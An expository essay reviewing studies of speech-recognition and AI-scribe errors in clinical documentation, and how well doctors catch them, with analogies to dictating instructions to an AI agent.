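The error rate also depends on who is speaking. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found error rates 1.5 to 2 times as high for people who speak English as a second language. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested recognizers on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, a recent open recognizer, had error rates of 4.4% for Australian accents, 5.8% for American, 7.8% for Indian and 8.0% for African. Whisper-small, an older model, had error rates of 11.5% for American accents and 20.3% for African.

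Better average accuracy doesn't necessarily close these gaps. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* also compared ethnic groups, using a different set of recordings. Whisper Large v3 had error rates of 9.4% for white speakers and 10.2% for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B was more accurate for both groups, at 2.8% and 8.5%, but its error rate was three times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. Accents can also affect whether an agent completes a task. In Ray and colleagues' retail tasks, varied accents lowered completion by 18 percentage points for xAI's voice agent and by only 1 point for Google's, though the accents were synthetic.

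Two speech recognizers with about the same average error rate can differ in how many of the important words they get wrong, even with the same speakers. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test built from 300 recordings of people at work. The recordings contain 1,482 values that software would need exactly, such as file paths, phone numbers and command options. Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values, losing about 188, while Parakeet preserved 78.8%, losing about 314.

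An instruction often needs several such values, and one wrong value can spoil the result. If a recognizer preserves each value with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that it preserves all k of them is

P(all correct) = pᵏ

The recordings contain about five values each (k = 5), so Whisper would get every value right in about 51% of them and Parakeet in about 30%. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. Even so, two recognizers with the same word error rate could differ greatly in how often their transcripts are safe to act on.

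Transcription software can easily get names and numbers wrong because the rest of the sentence gives few clues to the right one. If software writes "Hanson" for "Hansen" and the firm has a customer with each name, the agent has no reason to doubt the one it was given. The word "not" isn't among the kinds of value that Zhong and Bezzam list, so a recognizer could score well on both of their measures and still miss the word that protects the disputed records.

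Obvious transcription errors may therefore be safer than plausible ones. A person or a capable model will probably stop to work out what "Real lock open close parentheses" should be. But "Make a note of the ones still in dispute" sounds like something the manager might have said, so a rewriting step is likely to leave it alone or make it more fluent. Only someone who remembers what she actually said can tell that it is wrong. Doctors who dictate their notes have faced this difficulty for decades.

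## Errors that survive checking in dictated medical documents

Radiologists have used speech recognition to write their reports since 1981, and doctors dictated to typists long before that. Other people act on these documents, often without asking the author what she meant. A surgeon, for example, may operate on the side of the body that a report names. Doctors also have to sign what they dictate, so a hospital may have both the unsigned draft and the signed version. If the recording survives too, researchers can count the errors the doctor removed before signing.

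A doctor who reads her own note is checking a transcript. The wholesale manager also has to check which customers the agent deleted, and we can learn little from medical notes about how well people do that. Also, the people who act on medical notes are trained clinicians, who may call to ask about a dose that looks odd.

### What each check removed

The most detailed count of errors comes from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They studied 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health care organizations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software drafted each note. A professional transcriptionist then edited the draft and returned it to the doctor, who reviewed and signed it.

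To find the errors, the researchers had medical or pharmacy students transcribe every recording from scratch, replaying it at different speeds. They then compared the three versions of each note with the students' transcript. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| | Software draft | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
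|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

The share of errors that a check removes is

share removed = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

transcriptionists: (8,161 − 461) / 8,161 = 94%

doctors: (461 − 328) / 461 = 29%

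Transcriptionists also removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and doctors removed 49% of those that were left. Of all the errors removed between the draft and the signed note, transcriptionists removed 98%. The summary of the project's final report, published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2019), gives only the error rates before and after both checks, so a reader could take the fall from 7.4% to 0.3% as evidence that doctors proofread well.

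A doctor working alone might remove more than 29% of the errors, because the transcriptionists, who could listen to the recording, had already corrected the easy ones before the doctors saw the notes. The 29% is also a net figure. Doctors added information to 59 of the notes and deleted some from 37, and they may have introduced a few errors while removing others.

Doctors removed some kinds of error more often than others. By the published counts, they removed 61% of the remaining errors that Zhou and colleagues classed as nonsense (31 fell to 12), but only 24% of the missing words (174 fell to 133) and 18% of the added words (99 fell to 81). They removed nine of the 15 remaining medication errors, while the number of errors about the physical examination stayed at 15. The numbers are small, but they fit the suspicion that plausible errors are more likely to get through.

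One doctor dictated an order for the opioid oxycodone, 5 mg every four hours "PRN" (as needed) for pain. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, so the signed note has the patient taking the opioid every four hours whether or not it is needed. Like the manager's "but not the ones still in dispute", "PRN" limited the instruction, and the sentence still reads normally without it.

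Some signed notes also had obvious errors. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The doctors who signed these notes had presumably skimmed them or not read them at all. But we don't know how many notes came back with blanks, so we can't tell how often doctors failed to fill them in.

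The paper's "physician review time" measures the time from the note's return to the doctor's signature. The median was more than 23 hours and the average was over four and a half days, with a range from zero minutes to 146 days. These long times aren't evidence of careful review, because the note presumably spent most of that time waiting. The average recording had 507 words, which take about two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Colleagues can view a note while it waits for a signature, so they may act on an error before the doctor has looked at the note. An agent that starts work on an unread transcript creates the same problem much sooner.

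Doctors removed 59% of the remaining errors from office notes, but only 16% from discharge summaries and 19% from operative notes. (The paper's tables give two counts of the errors in office notes before the doctors' review, 128 and 239. The 59% is based on 128, because 239 doesn't fit the total of 461.) All the office notes came from one of the two organizations, so local habits may explain the difference. But doctors removed roughly half of the clinically significant errors from every kind of note.

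These counts are probably a little low. Two people marked the errors, and when Zhou and colleagues compared their work on 33 notes, each had missed about a fifth of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor changes to ordinary words. Still, unlike a busy doctor, they had an accurate transcript beside them and their whole task was to find errors.

### Dictating compared with typing

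Zhou and colleagues mention that typed notes in their earlier study had 0.45 errors per 100 words. The signed dictated notes had 0.3, so dictating with a professional editor seems at least as accurate as typing. The unedited drafts had about 16 times as many errors as the typed notes. The two studies examined different notes, which could easily explain the gap between 0.3 and 0.45 but is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference.

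Like people who dictate to an agent, many doctors now work without a transcriptionist. They dictate straight into the electronic record and correct the text themselves. *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition* (Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera, 2018) reports two trials of this arrangement with emergency doctors in Sydney. Each trial had 35 participants, 13 of whom took part in both. They did routine tasks such as recording an assessment, ordering a test and writing a discharge note. Each doctor did some with a keyboard and mouse and others with speech recognition, in random order.

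In the first trial, in 2015, the researchers counted 32 potentially harmful errors with the keyboard and 138 with speech. They suspected that technical faults had put speech at a disadvantage, so they revised the system to address 33 problems and repeated the trial in 2016. This time they counted 26 such errors with the keyboard and 137 with speech. Complex tasks also took 17% longer by speech.

Most of this difference comes from the technology rather than from how people compose or check. In the second trial, the researchers attributed 98 spoken errors, but only one typed error, at least partly to the software or its connection to the record system. The doctors used speech to move around the record as well as to dictate, so a command could fail or put the right words in the wrong field. The researchers attributed 36 spoken errors and 24 typed ones to the user, a much smaller gap. Their list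 of error types also includes mistakes that the doctor noticed and corrected, so the totals don't measure surviving errors.

In the second trial, the doctors left out parts of tasks more often when they spoke, 21 times compared with 3. Shneiderman's argument about working memory would predict more omissions with speech, but it would also predict most of them on complex tasks, and all 21 were on simple ones. Coiera, Kocaballi and colleagues (2018) argue in *The digital scribe* that speech recognition is useful for dictating long notes but may not suit operating a complex record system. That seems a fair reading of the trials. Instructing an agent falls between the two, since the user dictates text that serves as a command.

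Other experiments found that people were as accurate or more accurate when they spoke. In *Effect of Speech Recognition on Problem Solving and Recall in Consumer Digital Health Tasks* (Chen, Lyell and colleagues, 2020), 50 university staff and students answered a simulated chatbot's questions about diet and exercise. Participants had to remember facts about an imaginary person and do some arithmetic. On complex tasks, the median error rate was 11% whether they spoke or typed.

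The researchers scored the spoken answers from the recordings, so nobody lost marks for the software's transcription errors. The scores therefore reflect what people said, and the transcripts may have been worse. This makes the experiment a good test of Shneiderman's claim that speaking interferes with thinking, which it partly supports. People's median rating of mental effort on complex tasks was 3.2 with the keyboard and 5.2 with speech, and some said they struggled to work out an answer and build a sentence at the same time.

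Participants may have compensated for the extra effort, which would explain why they didn't make more errors. Chen and colleagues observed that most participants double-checked their answers when they spoke, reopening the window with the facts until they were satisfied. If so, speaking made them more careful, although complex tasks also took slightly longer. This explanation should be treated with caution because participants knew that the questions had right answers and that they were being tested, and the increase in errors with speech on complex tasks was close to statistically significant (p = 0.07).

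*Standardized Comparison of Voice-Based Information and Documentation Systems* (Peine, Gronholz and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in Germany in which 60 intensive-care doctors, nurses and medical students did six tasks with a voice assistant, a conventional computer system and paper. They averaged 0.28 errors with the voice assistant, 0.75 with the computer system and 2.37 on paper. The tasks took them 195 seconds by voice and 491 on the computer.

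Three of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the voice assistant. The participants also had little to compose, because the documentation tasks were commands such as "Document 20 mg furosemide now". The assistant asked for missing information and could look up results, so people had fewer steps in which to make a mistake. Peine and colleagues give this as one reason for the lower error rate. The advantage may therefore come from the automation rather than the voice, and a typed assistant might have done as well. Even so, the experiment suggests that short spoken commands can be accurate when the system asks for whatever the speaker left out.

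*Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment, along with work by Zuchowski and Göller that reported fewer errors with speech recognition than with typing. The study itself followed 52 nurses in German care homes before and after they received a dictation app. Afterwards, they spent about 15 minutes less on documentation per morning shift. The observers were employees of the app's maker. The researchers measured time rather than errors, so the study can't show whether the nurses saved time by speaking faster than they typed or by reading less of what they approved.

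In another comparison that favors dictation, Blackley and colleagues found an average of 2.9 uncorrected errors in typed notes and 1.5 in dictated ones, according to *Interfacing With the Electronic Health Record (EHR)* (Avendano, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022). The dictated notes were much longer, at 321 words to 181, so the rates were about 1.6 errors per 100 typed words and 0.5 per 100 dictated ones.

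Most of the errors were minor misspellings, which speech recognition seldom makes because it writes words from its dictionary. A typist's errors are often easier for readers to correct. In one of Zhou's examples, a doctor "counseled hom on risk of infection", and any reader can tell that "hom" should be "him". Zhou and colleagues also found a signed note that gave a patient a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass". A spelling checker would not flag that error, and the reader can no longer tell where the mass is. Counting these two errors equally makes dictation look safer than it is.

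### Reports that only their author reads

In radiology, speech recognition has often replaced the typist, which can leave the dictating doctor as the only person who reads a report before it is used. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports in a multilingual South African teaching hospital* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) examines a Cape Town department where, in March 2010, radiologists could either dictate to the software and correct the text themselves, or record a dictation for one of two experienced transcriptionists and check the transcript. The researchers took the first 300 reports of each kind from that month.

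Errors appeared in 25.6% of the reports from speech recognition and 9.3% of those from the transcriptionists. Clinically significant errors appeared in 9.6% and 2.3%, respectively. All of these reports had already passed the radiologist's own check.

The radiologists dictated all the reports, and either software or a person transcribed them, so this comparison can't be evidence that speaking itself causes surviving errors. The two methods also differed in whether anyone besides the author had a chance to notice a mistake. This supports the view that correction matters more than whether people speak or type. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists chose which method to use, and a single observer looked for errors in all 600 reports.

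Practice with the tool didn't seem to reduce errors. Four years later, when the department no longer used transcriptionists routinely, 24.3% of a new set of 300 speech recognition reports had errors. The hospital had upgraded a server but kept the same software, so the follow-up is evidence about the radiologists' habits, not about newer recognizers. Seniority made no significant difference either. Radiologists who spoke English as a second language had errors in 27.6% of their reports, compared with 19.5% for those who spoke it at home.

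Du Toit and colleagues cite earlier studies from other departments that found errors in 4.8% to 35% of speech recognition reports. In one of these studies, by Basma and colleagues, 23% of breast-imaging reports made with speech recognition had major errors, compared with 4% of those that transcriptionists typed, according to Zhou and colleagues. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (2014) covered 14 studies and also concluded that the software was less accurate than human transcription, although it delivered reports sooner.

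Error rates like the one from Cape Town may leave out some of the most dangerous errors. The observer there looked for mistakes in the text of each report, apparently without a recording. That method finds nonsense such as "anterior and posterior in the osseous artery". But if the software drops the "no" from "no intracranial haemorrhage", the remaining text is grammatical and wrongly indicates bleeding inside the skull, so someone who had only the text would have no way to count the error. Du Toit and colleagues warn about this kind of omission.

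A second reader who can look at the images has a better chance of catching errors. At University Hospital Basel, residents dictated reports with speech recognition, went over the case with a senior colleague, corrected the text and sent it to a staff radiologist for approval. In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining of the report proofreading process*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) used software that logged every word the staff radiologist added or deleted in 78,625 of these reports, and found about four such changes per report.

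The four most frequently changed words, out of nearly 20,000 different ones, were the German for "one", "none", "left" and "right", and they made up between 8% and 10% of the changes. In German, "one" is "eine" and "none" is "keine", so a recognizer that misses a single consonant turns "no bleeding" into "a bleed". Not every change corrects an error, because a staff radiologist who disagreed about a finding would also add or delete these words. But Vosshenrich and colleagues think that "one" and "none" were changed mainly because of recognition errors the residents hadn't noticed, and that "left" and "right" were changed because residents had confused the two sides.

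Better speech recognition could reduce the first problem but not left-right mix-ups, since the software may have written exactly what the resident said. Templates don't solve these either, because they can supply the standard wording but someone still has to say which side the lesion is on. Department sections that used structured templates had about 0.2 changes per report in the findings, compared with 2.0 in sections that used free text, but these four words were still among the most common changes.

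### Why authors miss their own errors

Du Toit and colleagues regard any error in a signed report as a sign of cursory editing. They list possible causes that include carelessness, time pressure and incentives that reward speed over accuracy. They also mention a "recency" effect, which makes people less likely to notice errors when they review a text right after dictating it.

The recency effect makes sense because a radiologist who has just said "no intracranial haemorrhage" still has the sentence in mind, and can read the "no" into a text that lacks it. Kellogg gives much the same explanation for why people miss problems in their own writing. Waiting before the review should help, but after a day the doctor may no longer remember whether she said "PRN", and a fluent sentence without it gives her no reason to suspect that it is missing. Half of the reviews in Zhou's study ended more than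 23 hours after the note came back, and most of the remaining errors survived. Transcriptionists don't have to rely on memory because they can replay the recording.

People who dictate to an agent usually reread their words within seconds, if at all, so they get the full recency effect, in which fresh memory of what they said can keep them from noticing errors. A manager who has just said "not the ones still in dispute" will probably think the transcript includes those words even if it doesn't.

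Doctors also underestimate how many errors they leave in their documents. Du Toit and colleagues describe a survey by Quint and colleagues in which most radiologists in a department put the error rate of their own reports below 10%, while the department's rate was 22%. In *Speech recognition technology for EDs may increase malpractice risks*, Foster Goss, an emergency doctor who worked on Zhou's study, says that clinicians in general underestimate their errors. Goss and other colleagues had examined 100 notes that emergency doctors dictated in 2012 and found 1.3 errors per note, of which up to 15% were critical, or at most about one critical error in every five notes.

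This misjudgment probably sustains itself. A doctor learns about the errors she misses only if a colleague happens to tell her. If she decides how carefully to read based on the errors she knows about, she will read too quickly and keep believing from experience that this is safe. Users of AI agents are in the same position unless something goes visibly wrong.

Emergency doctors turn to speech recognition because they have to see more patients in less time, and Goss thinks this pressure, rather than carelessness, may cause the errors. If so, the doctors most likely to dictate also have the least time to read, and comparing their notes with other people's would wrongly attribute some effects of workload to dictation. Du Toit and colleagues add that more thorough editing would cancel out the savings that made the software attractive. A department that counts on dictation to save time in effect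 leaves its doctors without the time they would need for checking.

### An automatic checker in Wuhan

A program can also check a report after its author finishes it. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that checks Chinese radiology reports at Union Hospital in Wuhan. When a doctor submits a report, the model takes a few seconds to check it for errors such as the wrong side of the body, the wrong unit of measurement or an organ that a patient of that sex doesn't have. If it finds one, it suggests a correction in a pop-up window. The doctor still decides what to do, because the model doesn't alter the report.

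In the year before the hospital introduced RadCLARE, the semantic error rate in finalized reports was 4.19% (23,909 errors in 571,264 reports). In the following 16 months it was 0.85% (7,408 in 873,030), a fall of about 80%.

Pan and colleagues say that they couldn't review all the reports by hand, so the error counts evidently come from RadCLARE, the same program that prompted doctors to make corrections. If so, any error that RadCLARE can't recognize would be missing from both figures, and the 0.85% would consist of warnings that doctors overlooked or rejected, some of them rightly. The figures would then show that doctors usually respond to the warnings, but not how many errors survived.

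The team also had radiologists search 1,000 reports from the earlier period by hand. They found 506 errors, of which RadCLARE detected 437 (86%), and it raised 58 false alarms. These results are good but hard to reconcile with the 4.19%, which would mean about 42 errors in 1,000 reports. A stricter standard among the radiologists can't alone explain the difference, because RadCLARE detected most of the same errors. Pan and colleagues describe the sample as random, so either it happened to contain far more faulty reports than usual or the program counted errors differently over the full year. Because of this discrepancy, the direction of the change is more believable than either percentage.

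The study also compared two periods without a control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. Several radiologists told the team that the reminders had made them more careful. If they were right, this may be a more lasting benefit than the corrections.

Most of the errors were what Pan and colleagues call spelling mistakes, often one Chinese word in place of another that sounds the same. In one example, "left lung business" appeared where the writer meant the upper lobe of the left lung. Both speech recognition and typing Chinese by sound can produce this kind of mistake. Pan and colleagues don't say that the doctors dictated, so their study is evidence about checking text in general. The rate of left–right errors fell from about 0.06% to 0.02%, a smaller proportional drop than for spelling. In the test against the radiologists, RadCLARE detected 77% of the left–right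 errors, its lowest detection rate for any error type.

A program that sees only the text can find such an error if the report contradicts itself. Radiology reports are well suited to this check because they describe the findings and then summarize them in an "impression". *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025) planted 397 errors in 100 reports and asked four language models to find them. The models, all from 2024 or earlier and weak by current standards, found between 73% and 88% of the errors, with almost no false alarms. On average, they found 73% of the planted disagreements between the findings and the impression.

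The manager's instruction has no such repetition. She mentions the disputed records only once, so if the transcript turns "not" into "note", a checker has no other statement to compare with the wrong one. A longer spoken prompt might include one, if she happened to explain that the firm needs those records for a court case. The repetition that makes dictated prompts tedious to read could then help a program or a careful person notice the inconsistency.

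### From a wrong word to harm

Tracing how errors affect patients is much harder than counting the errors. Zhou and colleagues looked at later records for the patients whose signed notes still had blanks, and found no sign that the omissions had carried over into other documents. They also cite an analysis of malpractice cases in which incorrect information, such as faulty data entry, was the most common contributing factor related to electronic records, appearing in 20% of the cases reviewed. That category includes typed errors, so we can't tell from this figure how many began with dictation.

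Relias Media's *Speech Recognition Technology for EDs May Increase Malpractice Risks*, the same article that quotes Goss, includes an example that comes closer to a case of harm. A woman returned to an emergency department with a worsening skin infection on her arm and received a prescription for an antibiotic that pregnant women should not take. The example ends with the prescription, so it documents exposure to a risk but not an injury.

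In another of the article's examples, a doctor dictated "inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia", meaning that the tests could not rule out a tumor, and the software wrote "adequate evaluation". A colleague who read this might well have stopped looking for cancer. Zhou's study lists the same error in the software's draft but not in the later versions, so somebody apparently corrected it before the doctor signed.

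These two examples suggest that many people can catch an error in medicine. A transcriptionist may hear the missing syllable, a pharmacist may query a prescription, and a patient may mention that she is pregnant. An error does harm only if all of them miss it, which is one reason thousands of errors in drafts can lead to few known injuries. When a manager dictates an instruction to an agent to delete customer records, the only check before the deletion may be the manager's own reading of the transcript. The doctors' results give little reason to expect that reading to catch a plausible mistake.

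Doctors who dictate a note can check it against their memory of what they said. An AI scribe removes that advantage because it drafts the note from the consultation, so the doctor has to check sentences she never dictated.

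## How clinicians check notes that AI drafts from speech

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes three stages in how an AI scribe drafts a note. A microphone records the consultation, speech recognition produces a transcript and tries to identify who said what, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Each later stage has only the previous stage's output, so a wrongly transcribed word or misidentified speaker can carry through to the note.

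Anything that nobody says aloud is missing from the transcript. If a doctor asks "Any chest pain?" and the patient shakes his head, the transcript contains only the question. The AI may then leave chest pain out of the note, or it may mistake the question for the patient's statement and report that he has chest pain.

Using an AI scribe is closer to delegating to an agent than dictating is, because the software decides what to write and the doctor has to judge its choices. But the scribe's task is the same at every visit, and the doctor doesn't have to specify it. We can therefore learn something from evidence about scribes about how people review AI work, but very little about whether speaking makes their goals vaguer.

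### How much doctors change

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try an AI scribe and used it for 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked them to rate some of the drafts for errors. The physicians rated 356 drafts and estimated how much harm each error could do if uncorrected.

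| Type of error | Drafts with this error | Drafts where it could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Might lead to unfair treatment of some patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Some drafts had more than one serious error, so 19 drafts, or 5.3%, had at least one. If the other drafts were similar, about 400 of the 7,545 had an error that could seriously harm a patient.

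These counts include only the errors that physicians noticed. The physicians rated drafts of notes on their own visits, typically about four hours later, and nobody compared the drafts with recordings. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, but another study, cited by Kuhn, found at least one error in 70% of drafts. The studies may have defined errors differently, but the physicians may also have missed some errors.

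The scribe's vendor measured how much physicians edited 960 of the notes by dividing the number of words they added, replaced or deleted by the number of words in the final note. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians may have signed the 143 unedited notes without reading them, or the notes may have needed no edits. The published figures are consistent with either explanation. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so all 143 could have been good enough to sign as they were. If physicians instead left notes unedited regardless of quality, we would expect about eight of the 143 (5.3%) to contain a serious error.

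The amount of editing also doesn't show how carefully someone reads. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes with editing data. They were presumably rewriting accurate text in their own style. But restoring a missing "not" to a 400-word note changes only 0.25% of it. The physician who changed 1.9% on average may have been careless, or may have corrected every error and left the style alone.

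British family doctors also seem to edit many more notes than they find errors in. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of 141 doctors who used AI scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of their documentation, while 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documentation.

To tell whether a doctor left a draft unedited because it was correct or because she hadn't read it, researchers would need to compare each draft and signed note with a recording of the visit, as Zhou and colleagues did for dictated notes. An unedited note would then count against the doctor only if the draft had errors. But a correct draft can go unedited whether or not she read it, so the researchers would also need to know how long she had it open. Hospital computers already record some of this. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used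 such logs to study what 75 health professionals in New York did with AI drafts of replies to patients. A log could show that a doctor signed a 400-word note after five seconds, which is too fast to have read it, but not whether she read a note she had open for ten minutes.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor the share of unedited notes for signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. That share would also rise if the scribe improved, so a hospital that updated its software could easily misjudge the cause of an increase.

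### Ontario's 20 approved scribes

Ontario's plan for catching scribe errors depends on doctors reading the notes. The province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 scribe systems for health professionals to buy. As part of the selection, it sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors used their own software to produce notes, which medical professionals then evaluated.

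The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found problems in the notes from all 20 approved systems:

- Nine systems invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of these did so in both.

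These figures count systems, not notes, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Two recordings are also too few to estimate reliably how often any one system makes a mistake. The figures could understate the problem, because the vendors worked unobserved. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

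The systems have probably improved since then. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests were several years old and that newer AI was better. His objection is fair if the figures are used to describe today's scribes, but it does not justify the selection process. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for a vendor's presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

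Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before a decision is made, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The audit doesn't refute this, because it covered the systems' drafts and not the notes that doctors signed. But it found that although doctors had guidelines to review the notes, the scribe systems did not require them to confirm that they had.

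The auditor recommended requiring vendors to build in such a confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed, but committed only to working with vendors on whether this would be feasible in future purchases. A confirmation would at least remind doctors of their responsibility, though they could click the button without reading the note. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk provided that procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. Neither the tests nor the minister's reply shows whether people review them well enough. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, asked her own doctor to look over the scribe's transcript because her voice sounded different from usual at the appointment.

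### What clinicians correct

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, University of California, Irvine, 2026) compared drafts by AI scribes with the final notes from 200 patient encounters. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two different scribes. The researchers found 713 edited passages and sorted them by what had changed, often putting one passage in several categories.

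The edited passages involved tests, procedures or other orders in 40.0% of cases, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 7.2% involved swapping everyday and technical terms, and 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded. In one example, "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID", which gives a usable dose of the epilepsy drug. In another, "due to" became "likely due to".

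Clinicians evidently read at least some drafts closely enough to change a dose. But the researchers sampled only edited notes, so they couldn't measure how many drafts clinicians left unchanged. They also had no recordings and didn't check whether the drafts or final notes were correct. If clinicians corrected every wrong dose and overlooked every missing symptom, these figures would make medication look like the scribes' main weakness.

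For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same team interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine about why they edit. Of these, 17 mentioned correcting inaccuracies, 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements, and 26 wanted notes that were more professional or quicker to read. Much of their editing would therefore continue even if AI scribes made no factual errors.

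Some of the errors clinicians described were obvious to anyone who knew the patient. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had come into the room to ask about. Clinicians also said an AI scribe might keep an early version of the patient's story unless someone explicitly restated the correction. Live voice agents can make a similar mistake when a speaker changes a date or destination.

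### Why omissions are harder to notice

Clinicians are likely to catch a wrong statement in an AI-drafted note more easily than an omission. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a draft from a heart clinic that included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about having had cancer. The same AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care. A cardiologist who reads the draft is likely to notice either mistake. But if the scribe leaves out that the patient denied having chest pain, she would only notice by recalling the conversation and thinking about what the note should contain.

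Omissions also seem to be the most common errors. Kuhn cites a simulation with five scribes in which omissions accounted for about three quarters of all errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on scribes, reports that AI invented 1.47% of the sentences in its notes and omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. It also reports that 44% of the inventions, but only 16.7% of the omissions, could cause major harm.

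Multiplying these figures gives almost the same rate of major errors for both, at about 0.6%. But a transcript is usually much longer than a note. Suppose, with made-up lengths, that a consultation has 200 sentences and the note has 30:

major inventions: 30 × 0.0147 × 0.44 = 0.19 per note

major omissions: 200 × 0.0345 × 0.167 = 1.15 per note

On these assumptions, a doctor who removed every dangerous invention from the note would correct only about one in seven of the dangerous errors. The exact ratio depends on how long the transcript and note are, but omissions outnumber inventions whenever the transcript is longer than the note.

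O'Kane and colleagues also cite a direct comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians did but invented more and added more irrelevant detail. An AI-drafted note could therefore be more complete than one the doctor wrote alone and still lack something she would have included.

Physicians at Davis reported omissions more often than any other error, but omissions may still be hard to notice in ordinary review. The rating form asked whether the draft had left out anything the physician would have included, which gave physicians a reason to search their memory. A doctor who simply reads a draft before signing it may not do that.

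### Giving reviewers known errors

Researchers can measure how well people review AI output by planting errors in it and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

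When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The effect may well be smaller for scribe notes. A radiologist who disagrees with the computer about an ambiguous image has some reason to doubt her judgment, while a doctor who never prescribed aspirin knows that a note saying she did is wrong. The experiment may be more relevant to agents, because someone who is unsure what she wants can easily accept a suggestion. The wholesale manager, for example, might let an agent choose the cut-off date for "old" records.

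Other researchers have planted errors in the conversation itself. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested which of an interpreter's mistakes two AI scribes carried into their notes. Medical students acted out five consultations in Spanish and English, and the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. The study didn't test reviewers, but a doctor who speaks no Spanish would struggle to correct such a mistake in a note, because she would have heard the same wrong version.

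A trial in Seoul shows how reviewers handled a real error in an AI draft. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. The AI worked from hospital records, not dictation or recorded conversation, so misheard words were not a factor.

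One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted them from the note, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This is encouraging, but it is only one error, and the physicians had written their own note on the same case not long before. A doctor at the end of a shift, or a manager reading an agent's report, usually hasn't written their own version first.

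Six drafts also left something out. Song and colleagues found that 21 of the 36 notes the six physicians had written by hand for those cases lacked the same item as the AI draft. They conclude that the missing items probably weren't important. But the physicians and the AI may instead have tended to overlook the same things, in which case a physician's review would be a weak check on the draft. The researchers don't report whether anyone restored the missing items while editing, so the trial provides evidence about catching an invention but not about catching omissions.

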